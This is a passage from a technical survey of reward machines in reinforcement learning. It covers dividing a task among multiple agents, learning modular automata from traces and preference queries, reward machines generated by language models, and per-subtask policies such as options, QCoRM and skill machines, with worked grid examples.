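$$\max\Big\{0,\ \sum_{i=1}^{N} V_i - (N-1)\Big\} \;\le\; V \;\le\; \min_i V_i.$$

Three agents that each succeed 90% of the time have a team success rate between 70% and 90%. For ten such agents, the lower bound is zero, and each would have to succeed 99% of the time to guarantee a team rate of 90%.

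### A division that fails the test

Corazza and colleagues describe a task that is harder to divide between two agents than it looks. In a flooding building, agent 1 has to close a pipe and unlock a door, in either order. Agent 2 waits for the door to be unlocked and then switches on a generator. If the generator starts before the pipe is closed, the task fails permanently. Agent 1 observes the pipe and the door, and agent 2 observes the door and the generator.

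The team machine has six states: the start, pipe closed, door open with the pipe still leaking, both done, failure and success. Agent 2 can't observe the pipe, so projection merges "door open with the pipe still leaking" and "both done". From these two states, switching on the generator leads to failure if the pipe is still leaking and to success if it is closed. Step 2 of the algorithm therefore merges failure with success, and step 3 marks the merged state as final.

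The consequences appear when agent 1 unlocks the door, agent 2 starts the generator, and agent 1 closes the pipe afterwards:

| Event | Team machine | Agent 1's machine | Agent 2's machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door unlocked | door open, pipe leaking | door open | door open |
| Generator started | failure | (not observed) | final, reward 1 |
| Pipe closed | failure | final, reward 1 | (not observed) |

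Both agents earn their reward and the team earns nothing. The composition accepts this sequence and the team machine doesn't, so they aren't bisimilar.

Neary and colleagues suggest letting agents observe more events when the test fails. Here agent 2 would have to learn about the pipe, but it would then observe every event in the task. The algorithm would merge nothing, so the interaction between the two subtasks would leave agent 2 with the entire team machine.

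Corazza and colleagues instead use the layout of the building. A one-way ramp separates the pipe from the door, so agent 1 can never close the pipe after unlocking the door. They express this fact as a small automaton, compose it with both sides, and run the test again. The test now covers only sequences that are possible with the ramp, and it succeeds. They also prove that adding a correct fact about the environment never makes a valid division fail.

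Once the division was approved, training the agents separately took about a tenth as many steps as training a central controller, across 50 runs. But the guarantee holds only if the expert's knowledge is correct. If the ramp actually worked in both directions, the agents could again collect their rewards for a flooded generator, and the test would not detect the problem.

### Agents that get in each other's way

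Even a division that passes the original test can fail, because the test considers only events. Neary and colleagues assume that no agent's movements affect another's. Shah, Lauffer and colleagues (2025) drop this assumption in *Learning Symbolic Task Decompositions for Multi-Agent Teams*. In their Repairs task, two of three agents meet at a headquarters, and then the team visits a red and a yellow station. Both stations are in a hazardous area that allows only one agent at a time, a restriction the reward machine doesn't include. An agent whose task ends at the yellow station has no reason to leave, and while it stays there, no other agent can reach the red one.

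Their solution is to show every agent the state of the overall machine as well as its own, and to add a small reward for completing the overall task. Without the overall machine's state in their input, the agents largely failed at Repairs, and they learned more slowly and less reliably in a cramped kitchen where two cooks have to get past each other. Removing it made no significant difference in environments where the agents couldn't obstruct one another.

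Shah and colleagues also let the agents discover the best division during training, using a program that generates ten valid divisions, tries them out, and increasingly favours those with higher rewards. This worked better than choosing one in advance by a fixed score, because many divisions tied for the best score. Yalcinkaya, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues (2025), in *Automata-Conditioned Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, train team policies that take the automata as input, so the team doesn't have to retrain for each new task. The values learned in training can then be used to decide which agent gets which automaton.

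Separate machines save almost nothing on some highly cooperative tasks. Zheng and Yu (2024), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with a Hierarchy of Reward Machines*, point out that when agents depend strongly on one another, each agent's machine can become nearly as large as the team's. They instead combine calls with parallel execution by having a higher-level machine call several subtasks at once and assign each to a different agent or group.

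In one of their tasks, three agents have to pass through a door that is open only while two of four buttons are pressed. The flat machine has 32 states and 24 paths to success. These paths are four plans, each repeated for the six ways of assigning three agents to three roles. The hierarchy contains each plan once and leaves the assignment to a learned policy. It has 28 states, only slightly fewer than the flat machine. Someone has to write 18 of them, and a program generates the other ten as five two-state machines.

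Of the four methods, only Zheng and Yu's learned to get the agents through the door. Neary and colleagues' projections failed, but the task violates their assumptions because it requires several agents to act at once and the door's state depends on where the other agents are. Zheng and Yu's hierarchy also has a central policy that chooses what the agents do next, whereas the projections are designed to work without one.

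## Learning the modules from traces and preferences

People wrote most of the modules described so far by hand. An algorithm can also infer them from traces or from human judgements, and several small machines should be easier to infer than one large one. However, the traces and judgements usually cover the whole task, and give little information about where one module should end and another begin.

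### Growing a hierarchy from counterexamples

Furelos-Blanco and colleagues infer their hierarchies with a method called LHRM, which they presented in 2023. It alternates between training the agent and revising the machines. The agent practises a fixed set of tasks in several layouts of the environment, and the environment reports whether an episode has ended in success or failure. There are three kinds of trace:

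- a goal trace ends in success, and the task's machine should accept it;
- a dead-end trace ends in failure, and the machine should reject it;
- an incomplete trace has done neither, and the machine should leave it undecided.

Each task starts with a machine of three unconnected states (initial, accepting and rejecting). When the machine misclassifies a trace, LHRM adds that trace to the task's counterexamples and calls ILASP, an inductive logic programming system, which searches for logical rules that cover a set of examples. The rules describe the machine's edges. If no machine of the current size fits all the counterexamples, LHRM adds one state and tries again. The machine it finds therefore has as few states as possible, given a limit on how many alternatives a formula may contain.

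The PAPER task, which takes an event $p$ followed by an event $w$, shows how a machine grows. Suppose the first goal trace is $p, w$. A single edge marked $w$, from the initial to the accepting state, would cover it. Then the agent reaches $w$ without $p$ and the episode continues, so the trace $w$ is a counterexample. An edge marked $p$ would fit both traces, but fails once the agent has produced $p$ alone. No machine with one non-final state fits all three traces, so LHRM adds a second, and ILASP can now find the chain $p$, then $w$. (In practice, LHRM collects a batch of goal traces before it builds the first machine.)

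LHRM works through the tasks by level, which is the height of a task's root machine. It trains more often on tasks with low returns, and moves up a level once the lowest average return exceeds a threshold. When it reaches BOOK, it already has machines for PAPER and LEATHER, so ILASP only has to learn the root machine.

The policies for lower tasks also help collect traces. Random moves rarely complete a long task, so LHRM picks lower-level policies at random and runs each one until it finishes. In a 13 by 13 grid with lava, an agent restricted to single moves needed 128 times as many episodes to collect the goal traces for MILKBUCKET, the task of making a bucket and filling it with milk. Short traces help too, so LHRM builds the first machine from the shortest ones in its batch. When it started from a single goal trace instead, it ran into timeouts in all four versions of CraftWorld.

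### How much faster the small machines are to infer

Furelos-Blanco and colleagues compared LHRM with three methods for inferring flat reward machines, called JIRP, DeepSynth and LRM. They also ran LHRM itself without calls. The average times for MILKBUCKET were:

| Method | Result | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| LHRM | hierarchy | 1.5 |
| LHRM | flat machine | 3.2 |
| JIRP | flat machine | 17.1 |
| DeepSynth | flat machine | 325.6 |
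| LRM | flat machine | 347.5 |

Only the first two rows isolate the effect of dividing the machine, and their times differ by a factor of about two. Even this may overstate the benefit, because LHRM infers only the root at this stage and had already learned the machine for the bucket. DeepSynth and LRM take much longer because they look for a machine that predicts the next label, which works badly when any event can happen at any time. DeepSynth's machines averaged 13 states and 93 edges, although four states and three edges are enough.

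The gap widens quickly with larger tasks. LHRM took a few minutes at most to infer hierarchies for BOOK, CAKE and a task that combines a book with a quill. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues found it infeasible to learn an informative flat machine for any of them within two hours. The smallest flat machine for BOOK has only eight states, so state explosion can make a machine infeasible to infer long before it is too large to read as a diagram.

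Some of the difficulty in WaterWorld arose because JIRP, DeepSynth and LRM label edges with sets of propositions instead of formulas, so a machine for touching red and then green may need 64 edges instead of two. The flat learners timed out on two harder tasks with several colours that LHRM handled in seconds.

A growing library of reusable modules also slows down the inference of each new one, because ILASP by default considers every machine from a lower level as a possible call on every edge. When Furelos-Blanco and colleagues let it consider only the machines that each task needs, learning was five to seven times faster in CraftWorld and 1.5 times faster in WaterWorld. They suggest narrowing the list of machines before the search starts, but leave the method to future work.

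### The designer still chooses the modules

LHRM must be given the propositions, a fixed set of tasks, the level of each task, and a signal for success or failure. It also assumes that a dead end in one task is a dead end in all of them. LHRM learns that BOOK uses PAPER, but only after the designer has listed PAPER as a task, provided its success signal and placed it one level below BOOK. It selects and connects modules from this list but doesn't discover that paper-making is a sensible module.

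The errand task shows what can happen when the listed tasks don't fit together through calls. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues didn't test this example, which follows from the method's rules. Suppose the designer lists the coffee, mail and parcel errands at level 1 and the whole task at level 2. LHRM should infer the three small modules easily. It then explores by running one errand's policy after another, so most of its goal traces finish each errand before starting the next. An eight-state root that calls the errands one at a time fits those traces, so LHRM may learn that root.

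The agent may eventually pick up the mail on its way to deliver the coffee and still complete the task. That trace is a counterexample to the current root, and a small correction can't cover every trace like it. A correct root needs at least 20 states because the errand modules can't track one another's progress. To learn it, ILASP would have to run a search well beyond the size at which flat inference failed for BOOK. If no such trace occurs, LHRM keeps the smaller root, which describes a different task.

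### Small automata that must all accept

Machines that run in parallel suit the errands better. Methods for inferring them come from research on automata rather than reward machines. Lauffer, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Deterministic Finite Automata Decompositions from Examples and Demonstrations*, infer a set of automata from successful and unsuccessful traces. Every automaton must accept all the successful traces, and each unsuccessful trace must be rejected by at least one automaton. This corresponds to running modules in parallel and giving one reward when all of them accept.

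The user specifies the number of automata, and the algorithm searches for their sizes:

1. Combine the traces into a tree, with one node for each distinct beginning.
2. Start with one state per automaton.
3. Ask a SAT solver, a program that looks for values that make a logical formula true, to assign every node of the tree to a state in each automaton. Nodes assigned to the same state merge.
4. If no assignment fits, try again with one more state in one of the automata.

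Many combinations of sizes may work. Lauffer and colleagues keep each solution that no other solution *dominates*. One solution dominates another if, after sorting both by size, none of its automata is larger than its counterpart and at least one is smaller. For example, a pair of automata with three states each and a pair with two and four states can both be kept, since neither dominates the other.

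In one example, an agent carries out two tasks in parallel, each of which requires one event to happen before another. The algorithm found a small automaton for each task, while the equivalent flat automaton has nine states, the same number as for the coffee and mail errands.

However, finding the two small automata took longer than finding one flat automaton. Lauffer and colleagues expected this because their algorithm has to search through combinations of sizes and return every undominated solution. Given ten traces, it could handle up to 11 automata within ten minutes for the simplest orderings.

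That last figure is weak evidence of whether the algorithm can recover 11 modules. Only five of the ten traces were unsuccessful, and only one automaton has to reject each. Five automata are therefore enough to reject them all, and any others can shrink to a single state that accepts everything. An undominated solution has at most five automata with more than one state, however many orderings produced the traces.

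The tree grows with the number and length of the traces, and so does the SAT problem. In *Efficient Decomposition Identification of Deterministic Finite Automata from Examples*, Meng, An and colleagues (2025) give an example in which five short traces produce a tree of eight nodes. Assigning these nodes to states in two two-state automata already takes 32 variables. They merge equivalent nodes before calling the solver, but keep a separate node for each unsuccessful trace, and report large gains in efficiency.

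They also propose a way to choose between solutions without fixing the number of automata. Their rule prefers the solution with the fewest states in total. If two solutions tie, it prefers the one with the higher entropy,

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{m_i}{M}\log_2\frac{m_i}{M},$$

where $m_i$ is the number of states in automaton $i$ and $M$ is the total. Sizes 2 and 4 have an entropy of 0.92, sizes 3 and 3 have 1, and sizes 2, 2 and 2 have 1.58. The rule therefore favours many small modules of similar size over a large module with a few small helpers.

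A preference for small modules can also affect which task the algorithm infers. Lauffer and colleagues applied their method to an expert's demonstrations in a windy grid. The expert had to reach a goal and avoid a hazard, and after touching one type of tile had to visit another before the goal. The three automata they learned captured this task exactly. An earlier system that searched for a flat automaton had inferred one that allowed a forbidden sequence of visits. Both approaches took about the same time. This is only one task, but here the division made the inference more accurate.

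### Learning from comparisons

Labelling a trajectory as successful is easy if the task has a clear end. For other tasks, people may find it easier to compare two trajectories than to score either one. *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* (Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri, 2023) uses such comparisons to infer a flat reward machine.

The REMAP algorithm builds on Angluin's L*, in which a learner asks a teacher two types of question. In a membership query, the learner asks for the value of one sequence. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a whole machine, and the teacher either confirms that it is correct or returns a sequence that the machine gets wrong. REMAP replaces membership queries with preference queries, in which the learner asks which of two sequences is better, or whether they are equally good.

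Comparing event sequences can reveal a machine's hidden states. In the coffee errand, the one-event sequences "coffee" and "recipient" are equally good because neither earns a reward. But when each is followed by a visit to the recipient, the teacher prefers the one that starts with coffee, so the two original sequences must lead to different states. REMAP records these results in a table, giving equally good sequences the same variable and adding an inequality when one sequence is preferred to another. When the table defines a complete set of states and transitions, a constraint solver chooses reward values that satisfy the inequalities, and REMAP submits the resulting machine as an equivalence query.

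The teacher's response to that query includes the correct value of any sequence that the machine got wrong. REMAP needs this information because comparisons only determine an order. Suppose a person ranks three deliveries above two, and two above none. Rewards of 3, 2 and 0 fit this ranking, as do rewards of 3, 1 and 0. But an agent may have to choose between two certain deliveries and an even chance of three or none. The gamble is worth 1.5 under both sets of rewards, so the agent should refuse it under the first and accept it under the second.

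Hsiung and colleagues prove that REMAP finds the smallest correct machine if the teacher answers every query correctly. They tested it on 14 tasks from the office and a crafting world, using programs as teachers, and it succeeded every time. In another version, the teacher checks a proposed machine on random sequences instead of comparing it with the true machine. REMAP inferred the right machine more often when the teacher checked more sequences.

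A human teacher would have a harder time, because answering an equivalence query exactly means reading the proposed machine and finding any error in it, which is difficult when the machine is large. Testing the machine on random sequences avoids this but may miss important errors. If each event in the errand task is equally likely, a random sequence of any length has less than an 11 percent chance of completing all three errands before touching a decoration. A machine that never gives a reward would therefore be correct on at least 89 percent of such sequences. REMAP's guarantees also require consistent comparisons, and people sometimes contradict themselves.

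### Two divisions that no comparison can separate

Even if a person could compare every possible pair of trajectories without error, the answers wouldn't determine how to divide the machine. Here are two versions of the errand task, both with modules that run side by side. The task gives its reward at the first step where all the modules accept.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee module | 3 states, 2 edges | 4 states, 5 edges |
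| Mail module | 3 states, 2 edges | 3 states, 2 edges |
| Parcel module | 3 states, 2 edges | 3 states, 2 edges |
| Decoration module | 2 states, 1 edge | none |
| Total | 11 states, 7 edges | 10 states, 9 edges |

Version A has a separate module for the ban on decorations. Version B puts the ban in the coffee module, which has an extra state called *broken*. If the agent touches a decoration, the coffee module enters this state and stays there, whether the coffee is still waiting, in the agent's hands or already delivered. The modules can then never all accept.

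Both versions give every trace the same reward. If $f_A(\tau)$ and $f_B(\tau)$ are the rewards for trace $\tau$, then $f_A(\tau) = f_B(\tau)$ for all $\tau$, so for any two traces

$$f_A(\tau_1) > f_A(\tau_2) \iff f_B(\tau_1) > f_B(\tau_2).$$

Every comparison between traces therefore has the same answer under both versions, and so does every question about whether a single trace succeeded. More data of this kind can't distinguish the versions, because these answers depend only on the combined machine.

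Expert behaviour has the same limitation. If the expert acts differently after two histories, Shehab and colleagues infer that the machine must be in different states after them. This shows which histories the machine has to distinguish, but versions A and B distinguish the same histories wherever the difference affects future rewards.

The choice still matters to anyone who reads or reuses the modules. Suppose another office needs only the mail and parcel errands, so the designer deletes the coffee module. The ban on decorations still applies in version A but disappears in version B, where the agent may then walk through them. A reviewer who reads only the mail and parcel modules can't tell whether the ban still applies.

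### Size penalties and named subtasks

An algorithm can break the tie by preferring smaller machines, but it is hard to put much trust in that preference because a small change in what the algorithm counts can reverse it. Meng and colleagues' rule would choose version B over version A because it has ten states instead of eleven, even though version B puts a rule about the whole task inside a single errand. If the algorithm counted edges as well as states, it would choose version A, with a total of 18 against 19.

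LHRM minimises only the states of the root it is currently learning. Calling an existing machine adds no states to this count, however large that machine is. This encourages reuse but doesn't guarantee that the whole hierarchy is small.

A more reliable solution is to ask about the subtasks by name. Suppose one trajectory touches a decoration and then completes the coffee errand, while another completes the errand without touching one. A person judging only the coffee errand would call them equally good. The coffee module in version A also ranks them equally, but the one in version B ranks the second higher, so this single comparison rules out version B.

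Questions about subtasks could also greatly reduce the teacher's work. Hsiung and colleagues show that REMAP's table contains at most

$$\bigl(n + m(n + |\Sigma^O| - 1)\bigr)\,(1 + |\Sigma^I|)\,n$$

sequences, where $n$ is the number of states, $m$ is the length of the longest counterexample, $|\Sigma^I|$ is the number of possible inputs and $|\Sigma^O|$ is the number of possible outputs. The flat errand machine has 28 states, including the rejecting one. If its seven events occur one at a time and no counterexample is longer than six events, the limit is 45,248 sequences. The coffee module has three states and two events, so with counterexamples of up to two events, its limit is 99. All four modules of version A together have a limit of 317. These are worst cases, and REMAP may need far fewer, but the difference is large.

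The teacher has to know what the subtasks are before answering such questions. As with LHRM, the inference is easier because a person has already divided the task into subtasks.

### Machines written by language models

A written description of the task often contains the missing names. For example, "Deliver the coffee, the mail and the parcel, and never touch a decoration" has a separate clause for the ban, which suggests version A. Several recent systems use a language model to turn such descriptions into automata. *L\*LM* (2024) combines examples with answers from a natural-language oracle, while others determine the structure from the description alone.

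*ARM-FM* (Creus Castanyer, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025) gives a model a written description and an image of the environment. The model writes the reward machine, Python code for the labelling function, and an instruction for each state, such as "pick up a blue key". A second model criticises the result, and the first revises it over several rounds. A person can then approve or correct the machine, but this step is optional.

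Creus Castanyer and colleagues describe the resulting machines as interpretable and easy to modify because they follow a natural-language specification. The instructions probably help, since "pick up a blue key" means more to a reader than $u_3$. But the model generates the instructions separately from the edges and the code, so a state with a clear instruction can still have an edge that leads to the wrong state. A reader who trusts the instruction may not check the edge.

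Their large-scale evaluation measures correctness rather than readability. They had language models of different sizes write machines for 1,000 tasks, and another language model scored the results. Larger models were more reliable. Mistral-Small was better at writing valid machines than at writing correct labelling code, so a reviewer who looked only at the diagrams would have overestimated its ability. We can't tell from a language model's high score whether a person would notice the remaining errors.

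*RM-VLM* (Parac and Ardon, 2026) comes closer to inferring modules. Its system first derives a shared set of propositions from all the task descriptions, so that the reward machines use the same vocabulary. A language model then divides each description into independent subtasks, writes a reward machine for each, and combines these into a single machine. The model may also add physical constraints from a description of the environment, for example that a drawer can't open until it is unlocked.

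Over ten runs on each of 12 tasks, 114 of the 120 combined machines were trace-equivalent to a machine written by an expert, meaning both treat every trace the same way. The other six were malformed. When the model received the expert's propositions instead of deriving its own, all 120 were correct. The policies in the main experiments used the expert-written machines, so their success rates don't measure the effect of mistakes in the generated machines.

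Trace equivalence is a strict test of the combined machine, but it doesn't test how that machine is divided into modules. Versions A and B of the errand task are trace-equivalent, so a model could write either and pass. Parac and Ardon call reward machines interpretable in general, but their system uses the combined machine, and they leave hierarchies to future work.

Their tasks also need few states. In the largest, the agent must visit six objects in order of colour: two red, then two blue, then two green. That takes ten progress states, compared with 64 if the agent could visit the objects in any order. A model that writes a ten-state machine correctly may still fail on one with 64 states. Comparing its machine with an expert's also becomes harder, because the expert first has to write all 64 states without a mistake.

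## Training a policy for each module

The ten-level hierarchy that requires $a$ and then $b$ 512 times reduces how much an agent must learn only if the agent reuses what it learns. In the 108-cell office, with four actions, a table covering every unfinished configuration of that hierarchy has 442,368 entries. An agent that learns one policy for reaching $a$ and another for reaching $b$ needs only 864 entries, because it uses the same two policies for every repetition. But each policy is then trained only for its own subtask and doesn't account for what comes next.

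### Options for formulas and for calls

Furelos-Blanco and colleagues train their policies as options. Sutton, Precup and Singh introduced this term in 1999 for a policy that comes with a rule for where it may start and a rule for when it stops. A hierarchy of reward machines needs two kinds:

- A *formula option* moves the agent until a label satisfies a formula on an edge, such as "coffee and not mail".
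- A *call option* tries to bring a called machine to its accepting state. It doesn't move the agent itself, but picks other options that do.

Each formula option has a neural network that takes only the environment state as input. Its reward is 1 when the label satisfies the option's formula and 0 otherwise. The BOOK task, in which the agent makes paper and leather and then visits a final location, needs five of these networks: $p \wedge \neg\ell$, $p$, $\ell$, $w$ and $b$. PAPER and LEATHER both end with $w$, so they share a policy for that step. All five networks learn from the same stored experience, so a step the agent took while looking for $p$ can improve its policy for reaching $w$.

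For choosing among calls, each machine has a network that takes the environment state, the machine state and the context. Suppose the root of BOOK calls PAPER, which takes $k$ steps and earns a total discounted reward of $r$ on the way. The network then moves its value for that choice towards

$$r + \gamma^k \max_{\omega} q(s', u', \omega),$$

where $s'$ and $u'$ are the environment state and machine state after the call, and $\omega$ ranges over the options available there. A call that takes longer is worth less because of the factor $\gamma^k$.

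Training all levels at once can be unstable, since a call to PAPER may fail early in training and succeed later without any change in the root. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues therefore store a call for training only if it achieved its goal. This probably makes the root overrate risky modules, because a module that ends in lava half the time is rated as highly as a safe one if its successful calls take equally long.

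### When events overrule the agent's choice

The agent keeps its running options on an *option stack*. To fill it, the program starts at the hierarchy's current state and keeps picking options until it picks a formula option, which then chooses the agent's next move. After each move, the program compares the option stack with the hierarchy's call stack and replaces any option that no longer fits.

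In this run of BOOK, the agent decides to make paper but steps on $\ell$ by accident:

| Event | Call stack | Option stack |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | empty | PAPER, then $p \wedge \neg\ell$ |
| $\ell$ | LEATHER | LEATHER, then $w$ |
| $w$ | empty | PAPER, then $p$ |

The event $\ell$ starts LEATHER, so the program interrupts the option for PAPER and puts LEATHER on the option stack. When LEATHER finishes, the root's network learns from the call as if the agent had chosen it. Without this correction, the agent would keep looking for $p$ while the hierarchy required $w$, and would learn nothing about LEATHER from this call.

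### Does the hierarchy speed up learning?

Furelos-Blanco and colleagues compared handwritten hierarchies with the smallest equivalent flat machines in a 13 by 13 grid divided into four rooms, each with a lava cell. They averaged results over five runs, each with ten random layouts. They tried two methods on the flat machines: their own, which uses options, and that of Toro Icarte and colleagues, which simulates experience in every machine state.

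On MILKBUCKET, the easiest of the three plotted tasks, agents learned about as fast with the hierarchy as with the flat machine. On BOOKQUILL and CAKE, they learned faster with the hierarchy. Both option-based agents used the same formula options, so the difference came from the call options, which give the agent intermediate successes such as a finished batter. The method with simulated experience was slower because it learned only from the reward at the end of the task.

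The hierarchy helped less where rewards were easy to get. In grids without lava, the agent eventually reaches the goal whichever options it picks. In a small grid or the tank of moving balls, it often meets the right objects by chance. Calls therefore help most in long tasks where a bad choice can end the episode.

### A shorter errand and a longer tour

Policies trained this way are at best *recursively optimal*, meaning each is the best for its own subtask, given the policies it can call. A policy is *globally optimal* if no other policy does better on the whole task. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues leave global optimality to future work.

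A small grid with two coffee machines and no walls shows the difference. The agent starts in column 3 of row 2 and has to bring a coffee to the recipient in column 8 of row 1. One machine is in column 1 of row 2 and the other is in column 5 of row 1.

| Route | Steps to the coffee | Steps to the recipient | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearer coffee machine | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Farther coffee machine | 3 | 3 | 6 |

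The option for "coffee" earns its reward at either coffee machine, so it learns to go to the nearer one. The option for "recipient" then takes the shortest route from there. Neither policy can improve on its own subtask, but together they take four more steps than necessary. An agent that learns values for every pair of environment state and reward machine state would find the six-step route, because the reward for the delivery also affects the value of each way of getting the coffee.

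The designer can fix this case by giving each coffee machine its own proposition. The edge's formula is then "$c_1$ or $c_2$", and Furelos-Blanco and colleagues' method creates an option for each alternative. The coffee module's network can learn to choose the farther machine because its reward comes at the delivery. But the designer has to know in advance that the distinction matters, and every added proposition requires another policy.

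### Rewarding a subtask for the length of the whole episode

QCoRM, Levina and colleagues' algorithm for coupled machines, also trains one policy per subtask but changes the reward for finishing it. To carry eight boxes to a station on a 10 by 10 grid, the agent learns nine policies, one for finding each box and one for reaching the station. These take 3,600 table entries, while learning over all the states of the agenda machine would take 204,000. While several boxes are left, the agent updates the policies for all of them at each step.

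The agent uses a second table to choose the order. The table stores $\eta(u)$, the expected number of steps to the end of the task, for every state $u$ of the coupled machine. After each episode, the agent moves the entries for the states it visited towards the number of steps it actually took. In the two-box example, $\eta$ is 12 for starting with box 1 and 10 for starting with box 2, so the agent fetches box 2 first. Sometimes it picks at random instead, with a preference for choices it has rarely made.

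This table still grows exponentially with the number of boxes, from 1,279 entries for eight boxes to about 11.5 million for twenty. But each entry is a single number and is not repeated for every grid cell.

Choosing a good order doesn't solve the problem of the two coffee machines, which is why QCoRM adjusts the reward. Let $K$ be the length of the episode and $K^\tau$ the time spent on subtask $\tau$. The algorithm keeps estimates of the shortest possible episode, $\bar K_{\min}$, and of the time that $\tau$ takes in such an episode, $\bar K^\tau_{\text{op}}$. It then calculates

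$$\delta = \max\{\bar K^\tau_{\text{op}} - K^\tau,\; K - \bar K_{\min}\}.$$

If $\delta = 0$, the subtask earns the full reward $\check R$. Otherwise it earns

$$\gamma^{\delta+1}\check R + \frac{\gamma^{1-K^\tau} - \gamma^{\delta}}{1-\gamma}\, r_{\min},$$

where $r_{\min}$ is the lowest reward the agent can get for an ordinary step. The second term vanishes if ordinary steps earn nothing. A subtask therefore loses reward if the episode was too long, or if the agent finished the subtask faster than it does in the best episode.

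In the coffee example with $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\check R = 1$, this reverses the preference once the agent has found the six-step route:

| Coffee machine | $K^\tau$ | $K$ | $\delta$ | Value with a fixed reward | Value with the adjusted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearer | 2 | 10 | 4 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| Farther | 3 | 6 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

The agent still has to discover the better route by exploring. Until it does, its best episode so far takes ten steps, and the nearer machine earns the full reward.

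### Results in four domains

Levina and colleagues compared QCoRM with four baselines, using ten random seeds per task. Three were ordinary learning over pairs, learning with simulated experience, and an options-based method for flat machines. The fourth was DiRL, which Jothimurugan and colleagues published in 2021. DiRL turns a task into a graph, trains a policy for each edge, and uses a shortest-path algorithm to choose the edges most likely to succeed. It trains the policies one at a time, each only to complete its own edge.

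| Domain | Subtasks in any order | QCoRM | Baselines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 2 to 8 boxes | optimal with two and eight boxes | with eight, simulated experience learned more slowly; options and DiRL failed |
| Office | coffee to 2 to 6 offices | learned faster than simulated experience | options sub-optimal; DiRL failed with six offices |
| Water | touching 2 to 5 moving balls | learned fastest | options and DiRL sub-optimal |
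| HalfCheetah, a two-legged robot | reaching 3 or 4 positions | the only method to learn four positions | ordinary learning and DiRL failed with three and four |

The options-based method learned the two-box task sooner than QCoRM. With three positions, the robot learned more slowly at first with QCoRM than with simulated experience, because QCoRM learns from completed subtasks only at the end of an episode.

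Simulated experience is at a particular disadvantage in Delivery because collected boxes disappear from the grid. The agent can't learn from visiting an empty cell what would have happened with the box still there, so the simulation has to leave out machine states in which that box remains. QCoRM also learned faster in the office, where nothing disappears, so the disappearing boxes aren't the only reason for its advantage. DiRL is harder to compare because its software doesn't let the user set the number of training steps in advance, so Levina and colleagues could plot only its final performance for training runs of different lengths.

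### What the optimality theorem assumes

Levina and colleagues prove that tabular Q-learning, which stores one value for each state-action pair, remains globally optimal with their adjusted reward. The proof assumes unlimited exploration and no positive reward for ordinary steps. It doesn't cover the neural networks used for the balls and the robot.

It also assumes that the best policy has the shortest episodes, and $\bar K_{\min}$ changes only when an episode is at least as short as the current estimate. If episode length is partly random, a few lucky episodes can push the estimate below the true average, and the agent then loses reward even when it acts optimally.

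Training one policy per subtask also assumes that one is enough for an optimal tour, which isn't always true. Suppose there is a coffee machine two steps to the left of a central cell and another two steps to the right, each with a recipient one step beyond it. The agent starts in the centre, takes a coffee to the left recipient, returns to the centre, and takes another to the right recipient. The best tour uses the left machine and then the right one, and takes nine steps. A policy that depends only on the cell and the subtask "get coffee" makes the same move from the centre both times, so the tour takes 13 steps. Adjusting the reward can't fix this unless the designer gives the two coffee subtasks different names.

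The starting position raises a similar problem, because the table $\eta$ holds one number for each machine state, whichever cell the agent is in. Levina and colleagues kept the start fixed in every experiment. If it varied, the agent would base its first decision on an average over all the starting cells, so it couldn't choose its first box based on which was closer.

### Combining stored skills without further learning

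*Skill Machines* (Nangue Tasse, Jarvis and colleagues, 2022) combines skills an agent has already learned, such as reaching coffee machines and avoiding decorations, to perform a new task without more training. It uses value functions that take the goal as an extra input. $Q(s,g,a)$ is the value of action $a$ in state $s$ when the agent is pursuing goal $g$, with a penalty for ending at any other goal. The agent takes the larger of the two stored values for "A or B" and the smaller for "A and B". A similar rule covers "not".

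To use these skills for a reward machine, the method works in three steps:

1. It plans over the reward machine alone, as if crossing any edge took a single step, and finds the most valuable edge from each state.
2. It makes that edge's formula the goal, and adds a ban on any event that leads to a state with no prospect of reward, such as touching a decoration.
3. It combines the stored values to match the resulting formula, and the agent acts on them until the machine changes state.

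In the office, the agent practised 11 basic skills for 100,000 steps in total and then performed near-optimally on four tasks without further training. Ordinary Q-learning failed to learn the hardest task, which involved delivering all the mail, then delivering coffee, and then patrolling four rooms. Where the combined skills fell short, Q-learning that started from them closed the gap.

These policies are recursively optimal too. Nangue Tasse and colleagues prove that the policies always complete the task if the environment is deterministic and the agent can satisfy the formula on every edge from every environment state. They also tested what happens when these conditions don't hold. In one test, they turned one coffee location into a trap that the agent couldn't leave. The agent went to the nearest coffee, so it failed whenever it started closer to the trap. In a harder test, the planning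 step picked an edge that required two events at once, which no cell allowed, and the agent never completed the task. In both cases, further learning led to an optimal policy.

The flat machine for the errand task would cause the second kind of failure. Its edges cover every combination of simultaneous events, so planning over the machine alone favours picking up the coffee, mail and parcel in one step. If the three are in different cells, the agent looks for a single cell containing all of them, which doesn't exist. The designer can prevent this by removing the impossible edges, but needs to know the office layout to do so.

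### Two value functions are enough, unless chance intervenes

The rules for "and", "or" and "not" come from the Boolean task algebra, which Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman proposed in 2020. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof (2026), in *A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra*, examine a version in which the reward at a goal is either high or low. All tasks must share the same states, actions, transitions and rewards for ordinary steps. Transitions must be deterministic, and there is no discounting.

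Under these conditions, the agent needs to learn only two value functions, one for a task where every goal earns the high reward and one for a task where every goal earns the low reward. For any other task, it takes the values for the desired goals from the first function and the rest from the second. The original proposal required six functions for 16 goals. Skill machines already trained only two, so the new method saves them only the time needed to combine values.

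Both functions still store values for each goal. In skill machines, a goal is a set of events, and the office's ten propositions and one constraint allow up to 2,048 sets. In practice the agent stores far fewer, because it keeps only the goals it has reached.

Chance removes the guarantee. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof describe an environment with one action for every non-empty set of goals. The action leads to a random goal in its set and costs 0.5 divided by the square of the set's size. With three goals, suppose that goals 1 and 2 are worth 1 and goal 3 is worth nothing:

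| Goals the action can lead to | Expected return |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 or 2 | 0.875 |
| 1, 2 or 3 | 0.61 |

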